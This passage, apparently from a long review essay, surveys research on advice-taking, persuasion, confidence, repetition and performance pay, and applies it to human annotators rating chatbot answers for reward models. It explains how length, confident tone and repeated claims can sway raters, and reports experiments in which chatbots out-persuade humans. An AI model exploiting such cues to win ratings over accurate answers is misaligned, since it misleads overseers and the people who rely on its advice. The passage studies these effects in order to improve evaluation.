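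The first stage is more useful for predicting an annotator's choice. If she would have told the patient to take two tablets and then has to choose between Answers A and B, she can keep her view or abandon it, but she can't choose a dose in between. A change that makes fewer people ignore advice might therefore affect which answer she picks. If it only makes compromisers move 50% of the way toward the advice instead of 40%, it might affect nothing, or only how strongly she prefers an answer on a five-point scale. Most experimenters report only the average weight, so readers can't tell which of these happened.

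### Why people favour their own estimates

Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021), in *Social information use and social information waste*, reviewed explanations for egocentric discounting. They found 45 studies that clearly showed people underusing information from others and only a handful that showed the opposite or no bias. The studies came from psychology, economics and research on cultural evolution, and covered several kinds of task besides estimation.

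People use new evidence well when it doesn't come from another person, and they combine two strangers' estimates sensibly, so difficulty changing their minds doesn't fully explain why they favor their own estimate over an advisor's. One common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the advisor's. Another is anchoring, in which the first number a person considers pulls later estimates toward it. A third is that people pay more attention to an estimate they worked to produce.

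An experiment that Jack Soll and Albert Mannes published in 2011 is hard to reconcile with any of the three explanations. According to Jaquiery's *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, they collected participants' estimates and later showed each participant her own estimate next to some advice, secretly swapping the labels for some questions. Participants then gave more weight to the advisor's number, which they believed was theirs, than to the number they had actually produced. They couldn't have known the reasons behind the advisor's number, and they hadn't worked to produce it. Morin and colleagues add that people still discount advice after making a series of unrelated estimates between their first answer and their last, which should have weakened any anchor.

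Knowing that an answer is their own therefore seems to be enough to make people favor it, perhaps because they think they are better at the task than others. People who are more confident in their own answers reliably discount advice more. Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich (2018), in *Some People Heed Advice Less than Others*, studied 793 people and found that those higher in agency, the side of personality that includes assertiveness, took less advice because they thought they were more competent. But as Morin and colleagues note, this doesn't explain why someone would expect to know more than a random stranger about a subject neither of them has studied.

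### Expectations from outside the laboratory

Jaquiery offers an answer. People outside the laboratory get advice from friends who haven't thought much about the question, from salespeople, and from colleagues who mean something different by "fairly sure". If participants bring expectations from these encounters into the experiment, they may discount advice that deserves equal weight because most advice they have received didn't. The formula above shows how little suspicion this requires. If someone expects an advisor's errors to be 30% larger than her own, the best weight is

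$$\frac{1}{1 + 1.3^2} \approx 0.37$$

which happens to be the average that Bailey and colleagues found for neutral advisors.

Jaquiery's *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context* used simulations to test whether a habit of discounting advice could evolve. In each generation, 1,000 simulated agents made 60 judgments, combining their own estimates with advice from others. More accurate agents had more offspring, who inherited the weight their parents gave to advice, with occasional small changes. In one version advisors occasionally gave misleading advice, in another their advice was noisier than the agents' own estimates, and in a third all the advisors were honest and equally able but some expressed more confidence than others for the same belief. The agents came to favour their own estimates in all three. The weights depended on details such as how bad the bad advice was, so the simulations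 show only that discounting can be useful, not that it evolved in people for this reason.

Jaquiery also tested whether people adjust to warnings about an advisor. Participants estimated the dates of events and received advice from two advisors. A computer generated both advisors' advice in the same way, but the instructions described one advisor as always trying to help and the other as sometimes trying to mislead. Even when participants judged a piece of advice to be honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the helpful advisor and 0.48 if it came from the other. Only 17 people remained in the analysis after exclusions. In a second experiment with 46 people, the labels applied to groups of advisors, and the weights were 0.55 and 0.44. These results suggest that expectations affect how people use advice. Because the expectations came from the experimenter's instructions, the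 results don't show that people ordinarily discount advice because of their experience outside the laboratory.

There are two reasons to doubt Jaquiery's account. First, Morin and colleagues don't see how the experiments differ systematically from ordinary situations, since people often revise an estimate of a price or a date after hearing someone else's. They also cite vaccine refusal as a sign that people underuse good information outside the laboratory. Second, Jaquiery predicts that people will discount advice less when a question has an objective answer, but Bailey and colleagues found the reverse for neutral advisors. They mostly compared different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain the result, but it still counts against the prediction.

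If Jaquiery is even partly right, egocentric discounting would depend on what each annotator has learned to expect from chatbots, so a developer could not treat it as a fixed trait that carries over to annotators. A contractor who spends the week looking for a model's mistakes might expect far more errors than a user who has received good answers for a year. The same person could also discount less as the models improve. A survey of annotators' expectations might then predict their behaviour better than the average weight that students gave to advice in experiments.

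### Signs of quality, difficulty and price

Experimenters usually indicate an advisor's quality with a label. In several of the studies that Jaquiery reviews, participants saw the same or equivalent advice with different labels, and gave more weight to advice labelled as an expert's. A label can influence people more than evidence of the advisor's accuracy. In one series of experiments on share prices, a label had a large effect, while experience of the advisor's accuracy had no clear effect at first, though it did in later experiments. In another study, participants gave some weight even to estimates that they knew came from a random number generator. These estimates influenced them about as much as advice from people who were not labelled as highly expert.

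Participants in a forecasting experiment gave identical advice less weight when it was labeled as coming from a statistical model rather than a human expert. Some newer research finds the opposite preference, so these labels don't reliably predict how much people will trust a chatbot.

People also take more advice when a task is hard. In experiments that Francesca Gino and Don Moore published in 2007, participants guessed people's body weight from photographs. Jaquiery reports that participants discounted advice less when the photographs were blurry than when they were clear, and that lower confidence explained part of the difference. When participants could choose whether to see advice, they nearly always chose to see it, even for the clear photographs. In a later study with photographs of coins in a jar, participants also discounted advice less when the pictures were blurry, and confidence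 accounted for the whole effect.

The experiments on difficulty fit the finding that people rely more on advice when they are uncertain, and they provide stronger evidence because the experimenters controlled the difficulty. But a blurry photograph is hard to judge because information is missing, whereas an annotator may find a medical question hard because she lacks training or has only three minutes. Predicting from the laboratory results that she will rely more on what she reads in both cases requires assuming that low confidence is what increases reliance.

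In 2008, Gino showed that people use advice more when they have paid for it. Her participants bought expensive advice less often than cheap advice but relied on it more. This could be because price signalled quality, or because the people who bought advice found the questions harder. However, participants also used paid advice more than free advice when they had no choice about receiving it, and more than the same advice when a coin flip had made it free. Gino explained this as a sunk-cost effect, in which people use something more because they have already spent money on it.

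The distance between the advice and a person's first estimate also affects how much weight they give the advice, but researchers disagree about how. Some found that people give distant advice less weight, others that they give it more, and others that advice at a moderate distance has the most influence. The evidence on confidence is more consistent, with people becoming more confident when the advice is close to their first estimate.

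### Learning from earlier advice

Most researchers measure how advice affects the estimate it was given for. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, asked whether advice on one question also improves a person's estimate on the next, before they receive any advice on it. In their first experiment, 189 students estimated distances between European capitals. After ten practice questions, some students received advice on each of 20 further questions and others received none.

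Students who received advice soon made better first estimates. Their average error was 49% of the true distance with one constant advisor and 46% with changing advisors, compared with 70% for students without advice. After revising their estimates, students with advice had an advantage of 28 percentage points, of which only 5 came from the revision and the rest from their better first estimates. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt think that students used the advice as a frame of reference. For example, a student who sees that her estimates are always longer than the advisor's can shorten her next one.

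In two further experiments, learning again accounted for at least three quarters of the benefit from useful advice. Participants learned from the best advisor even when nobody told them how good he was. Advice from the worst advisors didn't help or significantly harm their later estimates. But these advisors were extremely bad. When participants estimated the weight of household objects, the worst advisor was off by 523% on average, which is easy to notice. The experiments don't show whether people would resist advice that is plausible but consistently a little wrong.

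The tasks also left a lot of room for learning. Most students have only a vague idea of how far Lisbon is from Warsaw, and a few examples can correct their sense of scale. A doctor who grades answers about common drugs has less to learn, and she reads arguments rather than numbers.

### Annotators with and without an answer of their own

The table shows what the laboratory findings predict for two hypothetical annotators comparing the answers on the missed blood-pressure tablet, if those findings apply to annotators at all. One annotator reads the prompt and writes down what she would tell the patient before opening the answers. The other starts reading Answer A straight away.

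| Laboratory finding | Annotator who answers first | Annotator who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| People give their own estimate too much weight | She favours the answer closer to hers, even if the other is better supported | No prediction, unless she already has an opinion |
| People rely more on advisors who seem good | Signs of expertise in one answer pull her toward it, against the pull of her own answer | The same pull, with less to oppose it |
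| People rely more on advice when a task is hard | She gives up her own answer more easily on hard prompts | She relies more on whatever makes an answer look reliable |
| People use advice more after paying for it | Little or no effect, since she pays for neither answer | Little or no effect |
| Advice close to one's own estimate raises confidence | She gives the matching answer a stronger preference, such as "A much better" | No prediction |
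| Good advice improves later unaided estimates | Her own first answers move toward the model's usual answers | Her idea of a normal answer may move the same way |

Sensitivity to signs of quality (second row) doesn't depend on people having their own estimate to favour, as the finding in the first row does, so it is the safer prediction for the many annotators who judge without answering first. It predicts only the direction of the effect, and only for signs that differ between the two answers. For example, Answer B might gain an advantage if it alone claims to follow a cardiologist's advice. However, the labels in the experiments came from the experimenter, and participants had more reason to believe them than annotators have to believe a chatbot's description of itself.

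Discounting can push different annotators in opposite directions. Someone who would have told the patient not to double the dose leans toward Answer A, and someone who would have said to take two leans toward B. If annotators are evenly split, these errors cancel in the reward model. But suppose 60% mistakenly believe the patient should take two, and in an otherwise close comparison each annotator picks the answer that matches her belief three times in four. Answer B then wins 55% of the comparisons (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25), and the reward model learns to prefer the popular mistake. Asking annotators to answer first would therefore weaken the influence of a persuasive answer but strengthen that of common misconceptions, so it is worthwhile only if annotators know the subject.

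Even this prediction is uncertain. Bailey and colleagues excluded choices between distinct options, and the review by Kämmer and colleagues found weaker evidence of discounting in such choices. An annotator also sees both answers with their reasons, while most participants see only a number. In one estimation experiment that Jaquiery reviews, participants discounted advice less after thinking of reasons why it might be right, and more after thinking of reasons why it might be wrong. If this also holds for annotators, those who have to list each answer's errors should rely more on their own view than those who have to explain its strengths, even when both groups answered the question themselves first.

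The learning experiments further complicate the comparison between the two annotators. After 300 answers from the same model, the first annotator has probably absorbed some of its habits, so the answer she writes is no longer independent of the model. That may make her a better judge where the model is usually right, but if the model makes the same plausible mistake every time, she might start making it in her own answer before she has opened either of the answers she is rating.

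## Laboratory experiments on persuasion, confidence and repetition

Persuasion experiments are in one way closer to annotation than advice experiments are, because participants get arguments rather than just numbers. Psychologists have theories about when people judge a message by its reasons and when they judge it by its length or author.

### Arguments and cues

Two theories from around 1980 dominate this work. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people who are both motivated and able to think about a message take the central route, weighing its arguments. People who lack either motivation or ability take the peripheral route, relying on cues such as the speaker's expertise. Shelly Chaiken's heuristic–systematic model makes nearly the same distinction, but describes people who rely on cues as following simple rules, such as "experts are usually right".

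In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) tested whether personal relevance determines which route to persuasion people take. They told 145 students at the University of Missouri that they were rating recordings for broadcast quality. Each student heard the same speaker argue that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate.

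The researchers varied three things. They told half the students that the university might make such changes the following year, and the other half that changes would come in ten years, after they had left. They attributed the report either to a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. The recording contained either eight strong arguments, such as evidence that the exam had reversed falling test scores elsewhere, or eight weak ones, such as the story of a friend who took the exam and now had a prestigious job. The table shows the students' average attitudes toward the exam in standard scores. Students who heard no message averaged −0.18.

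| | Change next year | Change in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert source | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, high-school source | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, expert source | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, high-school source | −0.58 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to take the exam, strong arguments raised agreement by an average of 1.1 and an expert source by only 0.1. Among students who wouldn't, strong arguments raised it by 0.3 and an expert source by 0.7. The experiment was small, with about 18 students in each of the eight groups, and the difference in the source's effect was only just statistically significant.

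Students with nothing at stake remembered as many of the arguments as students with something at stake, but gave them less weight. A developer therefore couldn't quiz an annotator on an answer's content to find out whether she had weighed it.

Petty and colleagues also asked the students to rate how good the arguments were on a scale from 1 to 11. On average, students gave the strong arguments 8.9 and the weak ones 4.5. Rating arguments is closer to an annotator's task than reporting one's own attitude, and the students distinguished strong arguments from weak ones, so cues may affect graders less than the attitude results suggest. But these averages combine both levels of relevance, so they don't show whether the students with nothing at stake graded as well as the rest.

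Petty and colleagues chose their strong arguments because these had mostly produced favourable thoughts in an earlier test, so a strong argument in this research isn't necessarily correct. Suppose Answer B in the tablets example falsely claimed that only the weekly total of the drug matters. An annotator who doesn't know better might find this a strong argument, and careful thought could lead her to the wrong choice.

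### Larger tests of the theory

Later researchers tested the theory on much larger samples, mostly using a personality trait instead of personal relevance. This trait, need for cognition, is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The theory predicts that the strength of arguments matters more to people with a higher need for cognition, and a 1983 experiment found that it did. Many Labs 3, a project in which many laboratories repeated the same studies, repeated this experiment with 2,365 participants. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a database of replications, strong arguments again persuaded people more than weak ones, but the difference didn't reliably depend on need for cognition.

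Petty and two coauthors then changed the procedure and found the original pattern. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) repeated the changed procedure in nine locations with 1,219 participants. The pattern appeared again but was much weaker, accounting for at most 2.5% of the variation in attitudes.

In another classic experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann's *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, students read razor advertisements featuring either sports stars or ordinary citizens. Kerr, Schultz and colleagues' *Does traditional advertising theory apply to the digital world?* (2015) repeated the study with 673 people in three countries and reproduced only three of its 27 findings. However, in two of the countries, participants rated the advertisements' "strong" arguments as no more persuasive than the "weak" ones, so this version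 couldn't show when argument strength matters. Kerr and colleagues also cite an older concern that only researchers associated with Petty and Cacioppo got the results the theory predicts. Petty and Cacioppo argued in 1987 that failures to replicate their results most likely came from changing or leaving out critical features of the model.

Language models make it easier to test whether thinking harder about a message changes its effect. In two survey experiments, Argyle et al. (2025) had a model write political messages that opposed participants' views. Some messages were tailored to the reader, and some participants discussed the argument with the model, which should have made them think about it more. Neither approach was much more persuasive than a single generic message. This result is consistent with the two-route theories, since thinking harder should help only strong arguments, but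 it shows how hard it is to use those theories to predict the effect of a particular change.

The evidence that people prefer better arguments is therefore much stronger than the evidence that motivation determines how strong that preference is. In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the division of persuasion into two routes. They argue that cues and arguments are both evidence, and that people with little time or motivation use whichever is easier to process. In the classic experiments, the cues were usually shorter than the arguments. If they are right, a hurried annotator might rely on a short, clear reason such as "a double dose can make you faint" as readily as on an answer's tone.

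### Length and the number of claims

Annotators often compare two answers from the same model, so neither answer comes from a more expert source. Any cue that separates the answers has to be in the text, and length is the easiest to see. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, describe how people may learn the rule that length implies strength if strong messages tend to be longer and more detailed.

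Chaiken (1980) varied the number of arguments in a message and how likable the speaker was. Likability mattered more when participants had little at stake, and the number of arguments mattered more when they had a lot at stake. She took this as a sign that participants with a lot at stake were processing the content. Petty and colleagues objected that a person can notice that a message contains many arguments without thinking about any of them.

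In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo had students read either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, to separate the effect of number from that of quality. The number of arguments mattered more when the issue had little personal relevance, and their quality mattered more when the issue was highly relevant. Wood and colleagues summarise the result as showing that participants who seemed to be following simple rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three. This predicts that annotators with nothing at stake will prefer longer answers even when the extra points are poor.

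Much larger experiments with chatbots also show that quantity persuades, though perhaps not because people use it as a cue. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked participants how much they agreed with a UK policy before and after discussing it by text with a chatbot or a human persuader. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the chatbots shifted participants' agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, and elite competitive debaters shifted it by 8. The debaters had helped choose the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

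The chatbots wrote an average of 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote 54. In a second experiment, the researchers made some chatbots match the debaters' speed and approximate reply length. These chatbots were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The restriction also cut factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Because length, speed and the number of claims all changed together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

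Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why the groups that made more claims were more persuasive. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include one that a particular person finds convincing, or people may treat the number of arguments as a cue. Petty and Cacioppo's work suggests only the last explanation. If either of the first two is right, annotators who weigh every claim could still favor the longer answer.

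Participants also rated the persuader they had talked to, which is closer to an annotator's task than changing their minds about a policy. They rated the restricted chatbots about 12 points lower than the unrestricted ones on both the strength of their arguments and how much participants had learned. Participants were very poor at noticing errors, as the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. They had no instructions to check facts, so trained annotators may do better, but the result gives developers reason to doubt that high ratings for informative answers reflect accuracy.

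### Stated attitudes and real donations

Participants give up nothing when they move a slider on a policy question, so some of the change might be politeness toward the persuader or the experimenter. In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each participant chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with a professional fundraiser or about an unrelated topic. Compared with the unrelated chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

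This shows that chatbots can change choices that cost people money, though here it was at most a pound they had just received. It doesn't show that stated attitudes predict such choices. The chatbot used a different strategy in this experiment, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which chatbots' effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated and conversations dense with information did less to get people to act.

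Annotation is more like the attitude experiments, because the annotator gives up nothing by choosing Answer B. The donation is closer to the patient's decision. A developer who finds that annotators prefer B therefore can't tell from this how many patients would take the second tablet.

The effects also shrank over time. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the chatbots' effect on attitudes had fallen from 13 points to 2, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. This decline matters much less for AI ratings than for political campaigns, because annotators give their judgments minutes after reading the answers, when any effect is probably near its largest.

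### Confidence without feedback

In 2004, Paul Price and Eric Stone asked participants to compare two hypothetical financial advisors who estimated the chances that stocks would rise. One advisor gave more extreme probabilities than his accuracy justified, while the other's were about right. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident advisor and to think he knew more. Price and Stone named this tendency the confidence heuristic.

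Overconfidence can backfire when people find out about mistakes. In 2007, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had participants judge the credibility of witnesses. Participants believed confident witnesses more at first. But when they learned that a witness had made an error, they lost more trust if the witness had been sure of the mistaken detail, and a hesitant witness could then seem more credible than a confident one.

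These experiments suggest that annotators rate a wrong answer higher for sounding confident if they miss its errors, and lower if they find them. In an invented example, annotators compare a certain and a hesitant version of the same wrong answer. They pick the certain version 62% of the time when they miss the error and 30% when they spot it. If they spot the error in a fifth of comparisons, they pick the certain version 56% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.30), and the reward model learns to score certain answers higher. The preference reverses only if they spot the error in more than 37.5% of comparisons.

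Annotators seldom learn which answer was right, so they have to find most errors themselves. Mock jurors could also compare a witness's confidence with that witness's mistakes. An annotator who finds that Answer B is wrong may distrust the model that wrote it, but the same model probably wrote Answer A. At best, she can learn that this model's confident tone is a poor guide to accuracy, and only by seeing its errors on many different questions.

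Price and Stone's advisors expressed confidence as a probability, whereas a chatbot usually expresses it in words. The evidence on wording is mixed. An earlier experiment linked a language model's advantage over paid human persuaders to its use of maximisers, words such as "completely". In Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments, the chatbots used fewer maximisers and other emphatic words than people did, though they also hedged less. Accounting for these differences didn't reduce the chatbots' advantage, so confident wording doesn't explain it, though such wording may still persuade people.

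### Claims that annotators have seen before

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of trivia statements and later judge the truth of a second list that mixes some of them with new ones. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies with weak results that seemed to be missing, they found that repetition raised perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations. The table shows how the effect varied.

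| Condition | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Participants only read or heard the statement the first time | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| They did an unrelated task, such as rating its interest | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| They judged its truth the first time | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| They received a warning at first exposure that some statements might be false | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 |
| They received no such warning | 0.44 | 0.32 to 0.57 |
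| They received a sign that the particular statement was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |
| The second version kept the meaning but changed the words | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 |

General warnings made no reliable difference once Ye and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies, although one experiment found that they helped. Judging a statement's truth at first exposure reduced the effect much more, but this protection seems to fade after about two days. The effect also persists when participants earn money for accuracy or already know the relevant facts. Knowledge seems to help mainly when people use it. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants who fact-checked statements as they read them showed a smaller effect, at least when they knew enough to do so.

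The results Ye and colleagues report vary enough between studies to imply that about one in five new measurements would have a true effect below zero, even though the average is clearly positive. That share is probably too high for ordinary repetition, because the estimate includes studies in which participants had reason to think a statement was false.

Each further repetition of a statement adds less to how true it seems. In Hassan and Barber's second experiment, 57 people rated how interesting trivia statements were, seeing some once and others 9, 18 or 27 times. A week later they rated the truth of these statements and new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. New statements averaged 3.64, those seen once 4.26, and those seen 27 times 4.87, so a single earlier exposure produced half of the increase. All the statements were true, although participants were unlikely to know that.

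An annotator who reads hundreds of answers from one model will see some claims repeatedly, usually in slightly different words. The experiments suggest that repetition makes a claim more believable even when the wording changes, although only 16 of the 366 measurements in the meta-analysis tested this. Suppose the model often repeats the myth that people should take a double dose after missing one. By the twentieth answer, an annotator may find the myth more plausible and choose an answer that contains it over one that gives correct but less familiar advice. If both answers contain the same familiar claim, repetition gives neither an advantage.

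How likely this is depends on what the annotator does when she first reads the claim. If she judges whether each answer is true, the effect should be close to zero in the short term. If she mainly judges tone or formatting, the effect should be larger, because her task is more like rating how interesting a statement is. She may also notice that a claim seems familiar only because the model keeps making it. *The Trajectory of Truth* suggests that the effect should weaken when people recognise where the familiarity comes from. Repetition within a single text may also limit the effect. In one experiment, when a newspaper article repeated a claim up to seven times, readers became more likely to see it as an attempt to persuade them and trusted the speaker less.

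### Low personal relevance and instructions to evaluate

The two-route theories can support opposite predictions about annotators. An annotator who compares advice on someone else's tablets has no personal stake in the answer, so the theories would predict that she relies on cues, like the students who would graduate long before the new exam. But she has been told to evaluate the answers and may lose work if a reviewer disagrees with her, which gives her a motive to weigh the arguments.

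The 1981 experiment shows that people asked to evaluate something don't always scrutinize it. Every student thought the job was to rate the recordings, but those with nothing at stake still relied mostly on the source. However, they were asked to rate broadcast quality, which directed their attention to the sound. *Cognitive effort in additive task groups* describes a task more like annotation, in which 23 men evaluated a series of job descriptions. Those who believed that other people shared responsibility for the task evaluated fewer descriptions and used simpler strategies. The sample was tiny, but an annotator who knows that several others will judge the same comparison might also put in less effort.

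The best counterevidence comes from research on repetition. Participants had no personal stake in the trivia, but repetition had a much smaller effect when the experimenter had asked them to judge whether it was true. So an instruction can make people more critical even when the subject doesn't matter to them. However, those participants judged one sentence at a time, while an annotator may have to judge dozens of claims in two long answers.

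The conflict is easier to resolve for particular claims than for annotators in general, because the theories require ability as well as motive. An instruction to check medical safety gives a pharmacist and a generalist the same motive. The pharmacist can recognise that doubling the dose is bad advice, and should pick Answer A whatever its tone. The generalist may try just as hard, but with five minutes and no search tool, she may still rely on which answer sounds more certain. Cues should therefore have the least influence on claims that the instructions mention and annotators can check quickly, and the most where checking requires knowledge or time they lack.

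## Experiments on stakes, pay and consequences

Annotators may rely on tone because they have no reason to think harder, and a developer who suspects this could pay them for accuracy. Two-route theories of persuasion predict that this will help only annotators who can already tell good advice from bad, because pay motivates people to think harder but doesn't teach them how to judge advice. Most experiments on paying people for accuracy fit that prediction.

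When people say that annotators have nothing at stake, they may mean that an error does little harm, that the harm falls on someone else, that pay doesn't depend on accuracy, or that nobody asks them to justify their ratings. These conditions don't always occur together, as the table shows.

| | How much an error matters | Who bears the cost | Does pay depend on accuracy? | Must she justify her judgment? |
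|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deciding about the tablet | A lot | The patient | No | No |
| Contractor on an ordinary comparison | Possibly a lot | People who later use the model | No | Sometimes, in written feedback |
| Contractor on a gold question | Little, since the company knows the answer | The contractor, if she fails the check | Often | As for an ordinary comparison |
| Participant in a typical experiment with performance pay | A lost bonus | The participant | Yes | No |

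Most experimenters have varied pay. Their results say much less about what an annotator would choose if she had to take the tablets herself.

### When pay improves judgment

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that compared people who earned nothing, a little or a lot for good performance. They gathered the studies informally, so their counts are only a rough guide. The most common result was no change in average performance, though pay often made answers less scattered. If annotators respond the same way, performance pay would reduce the random noise in a developer's comparisons but wouldn't remove a shared preference for confident answers.

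Performance pay helped with some tasks. In one experiment, participants studied 28 checks that an auditor might look for in a firm. Some received a flat fee, while others earned 10 cents for each check they remembered, with a $5 bonus for the top five people. The second group worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 checks on average, compared with 9.8 in the flat-fee group. When participants only had to recognise the checks on a new list, performance pay made little difference (16.3 against 15.8).

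Pay can also make judgments worse. In another experiment, participants used students' grades to predict who had won honours. They had a simple formula that was right 70% of the time, and the experimenters warned them that it was hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and got 66% right. Those who earned money for their predictions tended to abandon the formula for their own judgment and got 63% right. An annotator who can earn a bonus might likewise overrule a sound guideline.

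Camerer and Hogarth explain this pattern by separating effort from skill. Pay can increase effort, but effort improves a judgment only if the person has the skills the task needs and isn't already doing nearly as well as possible. A bonus may therefore help an annotator notice that an answer contradicts itself, but it won't help her judge whether a double dose is safe unless she can look it up.

Another review that Camerer and Hogarth discuss found 47 studies of pay in applied psychology. Of these, 41 measured how much people produced, and most found that pay increased it. Only six measured quality, and they found weak effects. Developers who pay raters by the task already reward quantity but still need to improve quality, where the evidence that pay helps is weaker.

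Two other patterns in the 74 studies suggest that pay might affect annotators more than it affects typical participants. Introducing a small reward changed behaviour more often than raising an existing one. Camerer and Hogarth also point out that people who volunteer for experiments tend to want to do well anyway, so money adds less motivation. Annotators who have been grading chatbots for weeks may be less eager to do well.

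### A month's income for a right answer

The null results might mean that a few dollars isn't enough. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, therefore gave 600 students in Nairobi a chance to earn a bonus of 13,000 Kenyan shillings, about $130, more than the median student's monthly income. Another 636 students could earn $1.30, a normal amount for a laboratory experiment. Each student first answered two questions about one bias for a flat fee, then two questions about a different bias for the bonus. The experimenters picked one of the last two questions at random to determine the bonus.

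The experiment covered four well-known biases. In one task, students estimated how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram, given that 1% of women her age have it, the test detects 80% of cancers and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. The answer is about 8%, but people usually guess much higher because they neglect how rare the disease is. In another task, students chose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Both tasks had an abstract version and a more intuitive one. A third set of questions had tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 shillings, not 10.

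| Task | Correct with the $1.30 bonus | Change with the $130 bonus | Largest gain within the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | +10 points | 18 points |
| Rare disease, abstract | 11% | −3 points | 4 points |
| Rare disease, intuitive | 25% | +8 points | 18 points |
| Card task, abstract | 19% | −5 points | 3 points |
| Card task, intuitive | 59% | +3 points | 14 points |

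Only the first of these changes was statistically significant. Students tried harder for the large bonus, spending 39% more time on each question, but an extra minute on a question was associated with only about a one-point higher chance of getting it right. Enke and colleagues conclude that most of the tasks require the right way of looking at the problem, which extra effort doesn't easily produce. The bat-and-ball question is different because people who check the tempting answer can easily see that it is wrong.

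The fourth bias was anchoring. Students used their phone number and year of birth to generate a number near 20 or near 80, then estimated an unrelated quantity, such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. Those with the higher number gave estimates about 30 points higher, whichever bonus they could win.

Enke and colleagues asked 68 economists and Harvard students who knew the field to predict the results. On average, they predicted that the large bonus would improve performance by about a quarter, which was more than it did. Performance also differed little between paid and unpaid questions, but this comparison is less reliable because the students in the experiment always answered the unpaid questions first.

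Other experiments on anchoring had different results. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020) describes a theory by Lieder and Griffiths in which people adjust away from an anchor until further adjustment is no longer worth the time. Anchoring should then be strongest when time is valuable and errors carry no penalty. Lieder and colleagues found that anchoring varied with both the value of time and the penalty for errors, and that pay could reduce it. Enke and colleagues reject this explanation based on their results, but they changed only the reward for accuracy. Their students in Nairobi had up to 100 minutes and none used it all, whereas a contractor who runs over her allotted time can lose pay. Their results therefore don't show how much of her bias would disappear if she had longer.

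More effort also could not have given the students missing facts, because the card task and the mammogram question already contained everything they needed. But an annotator with a search tool can find missing facts by putting in more effort. The experiment therefore gives a developer good reason to doubt that money alone will correct faulty reasoning, but less reason to doubt that money would make annotators check more facts.

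### Performance pay on crowd platforms

Studies of crowd workers are closer to annotation, and their results on pay are mixed. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) cite a 2015 study by Chien-Ju Ho and coauthors as evidence that performance pay can increase engagement. They cite studies by Aaron Shaw and coauthors (2011) and Ming Yin and coauthors (2013) as evidence that it has no effect. They add that higher fixed pay doesn't consistently improve labels either.

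The three studies conflict less than they seem to. Ho and coauthors found that bonuses improved work on tasks where extra effort could produce a better result, provided the bonus was large enough to notice. This matches Camerer and Hogarth's explanation. Ho and coauthors also suggested that workers on Mechanical Turk treat even ordinary pay as partly dependent on performance, because clients can reject bad work. If so, experiments that add a bonus compare a stronger incentive with a weaker one, rather than with no incentive.

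Yin and coauthors found that the size of a bonus had no effect by itself, but workers did better when the bonus rose from one task to the next and worse when it fell. Shaw and coauthors tested many schemes, most of which did little. Accuracy improved when they combined money with an instruction to think about how other workers would respond. This combination can work well when the typical answer is right, but it could be harmful in preference annotation, because an annotator who expects others to favour the confident answer would have a financial reason to favour it too.

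### Checking an AI's figures for a small bonus

Beck and colleagues ran one of the largest experiments on people who check AI output. They paid 2,784 US crowd workers on Prolific £1.95 each to look at ten tables from company reports. Above each table was a claim, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the worker marked correct or incorrect. The researchers, not an AI, wrote the claims so they could control which ones were wrong, and they had expert labels for every table.

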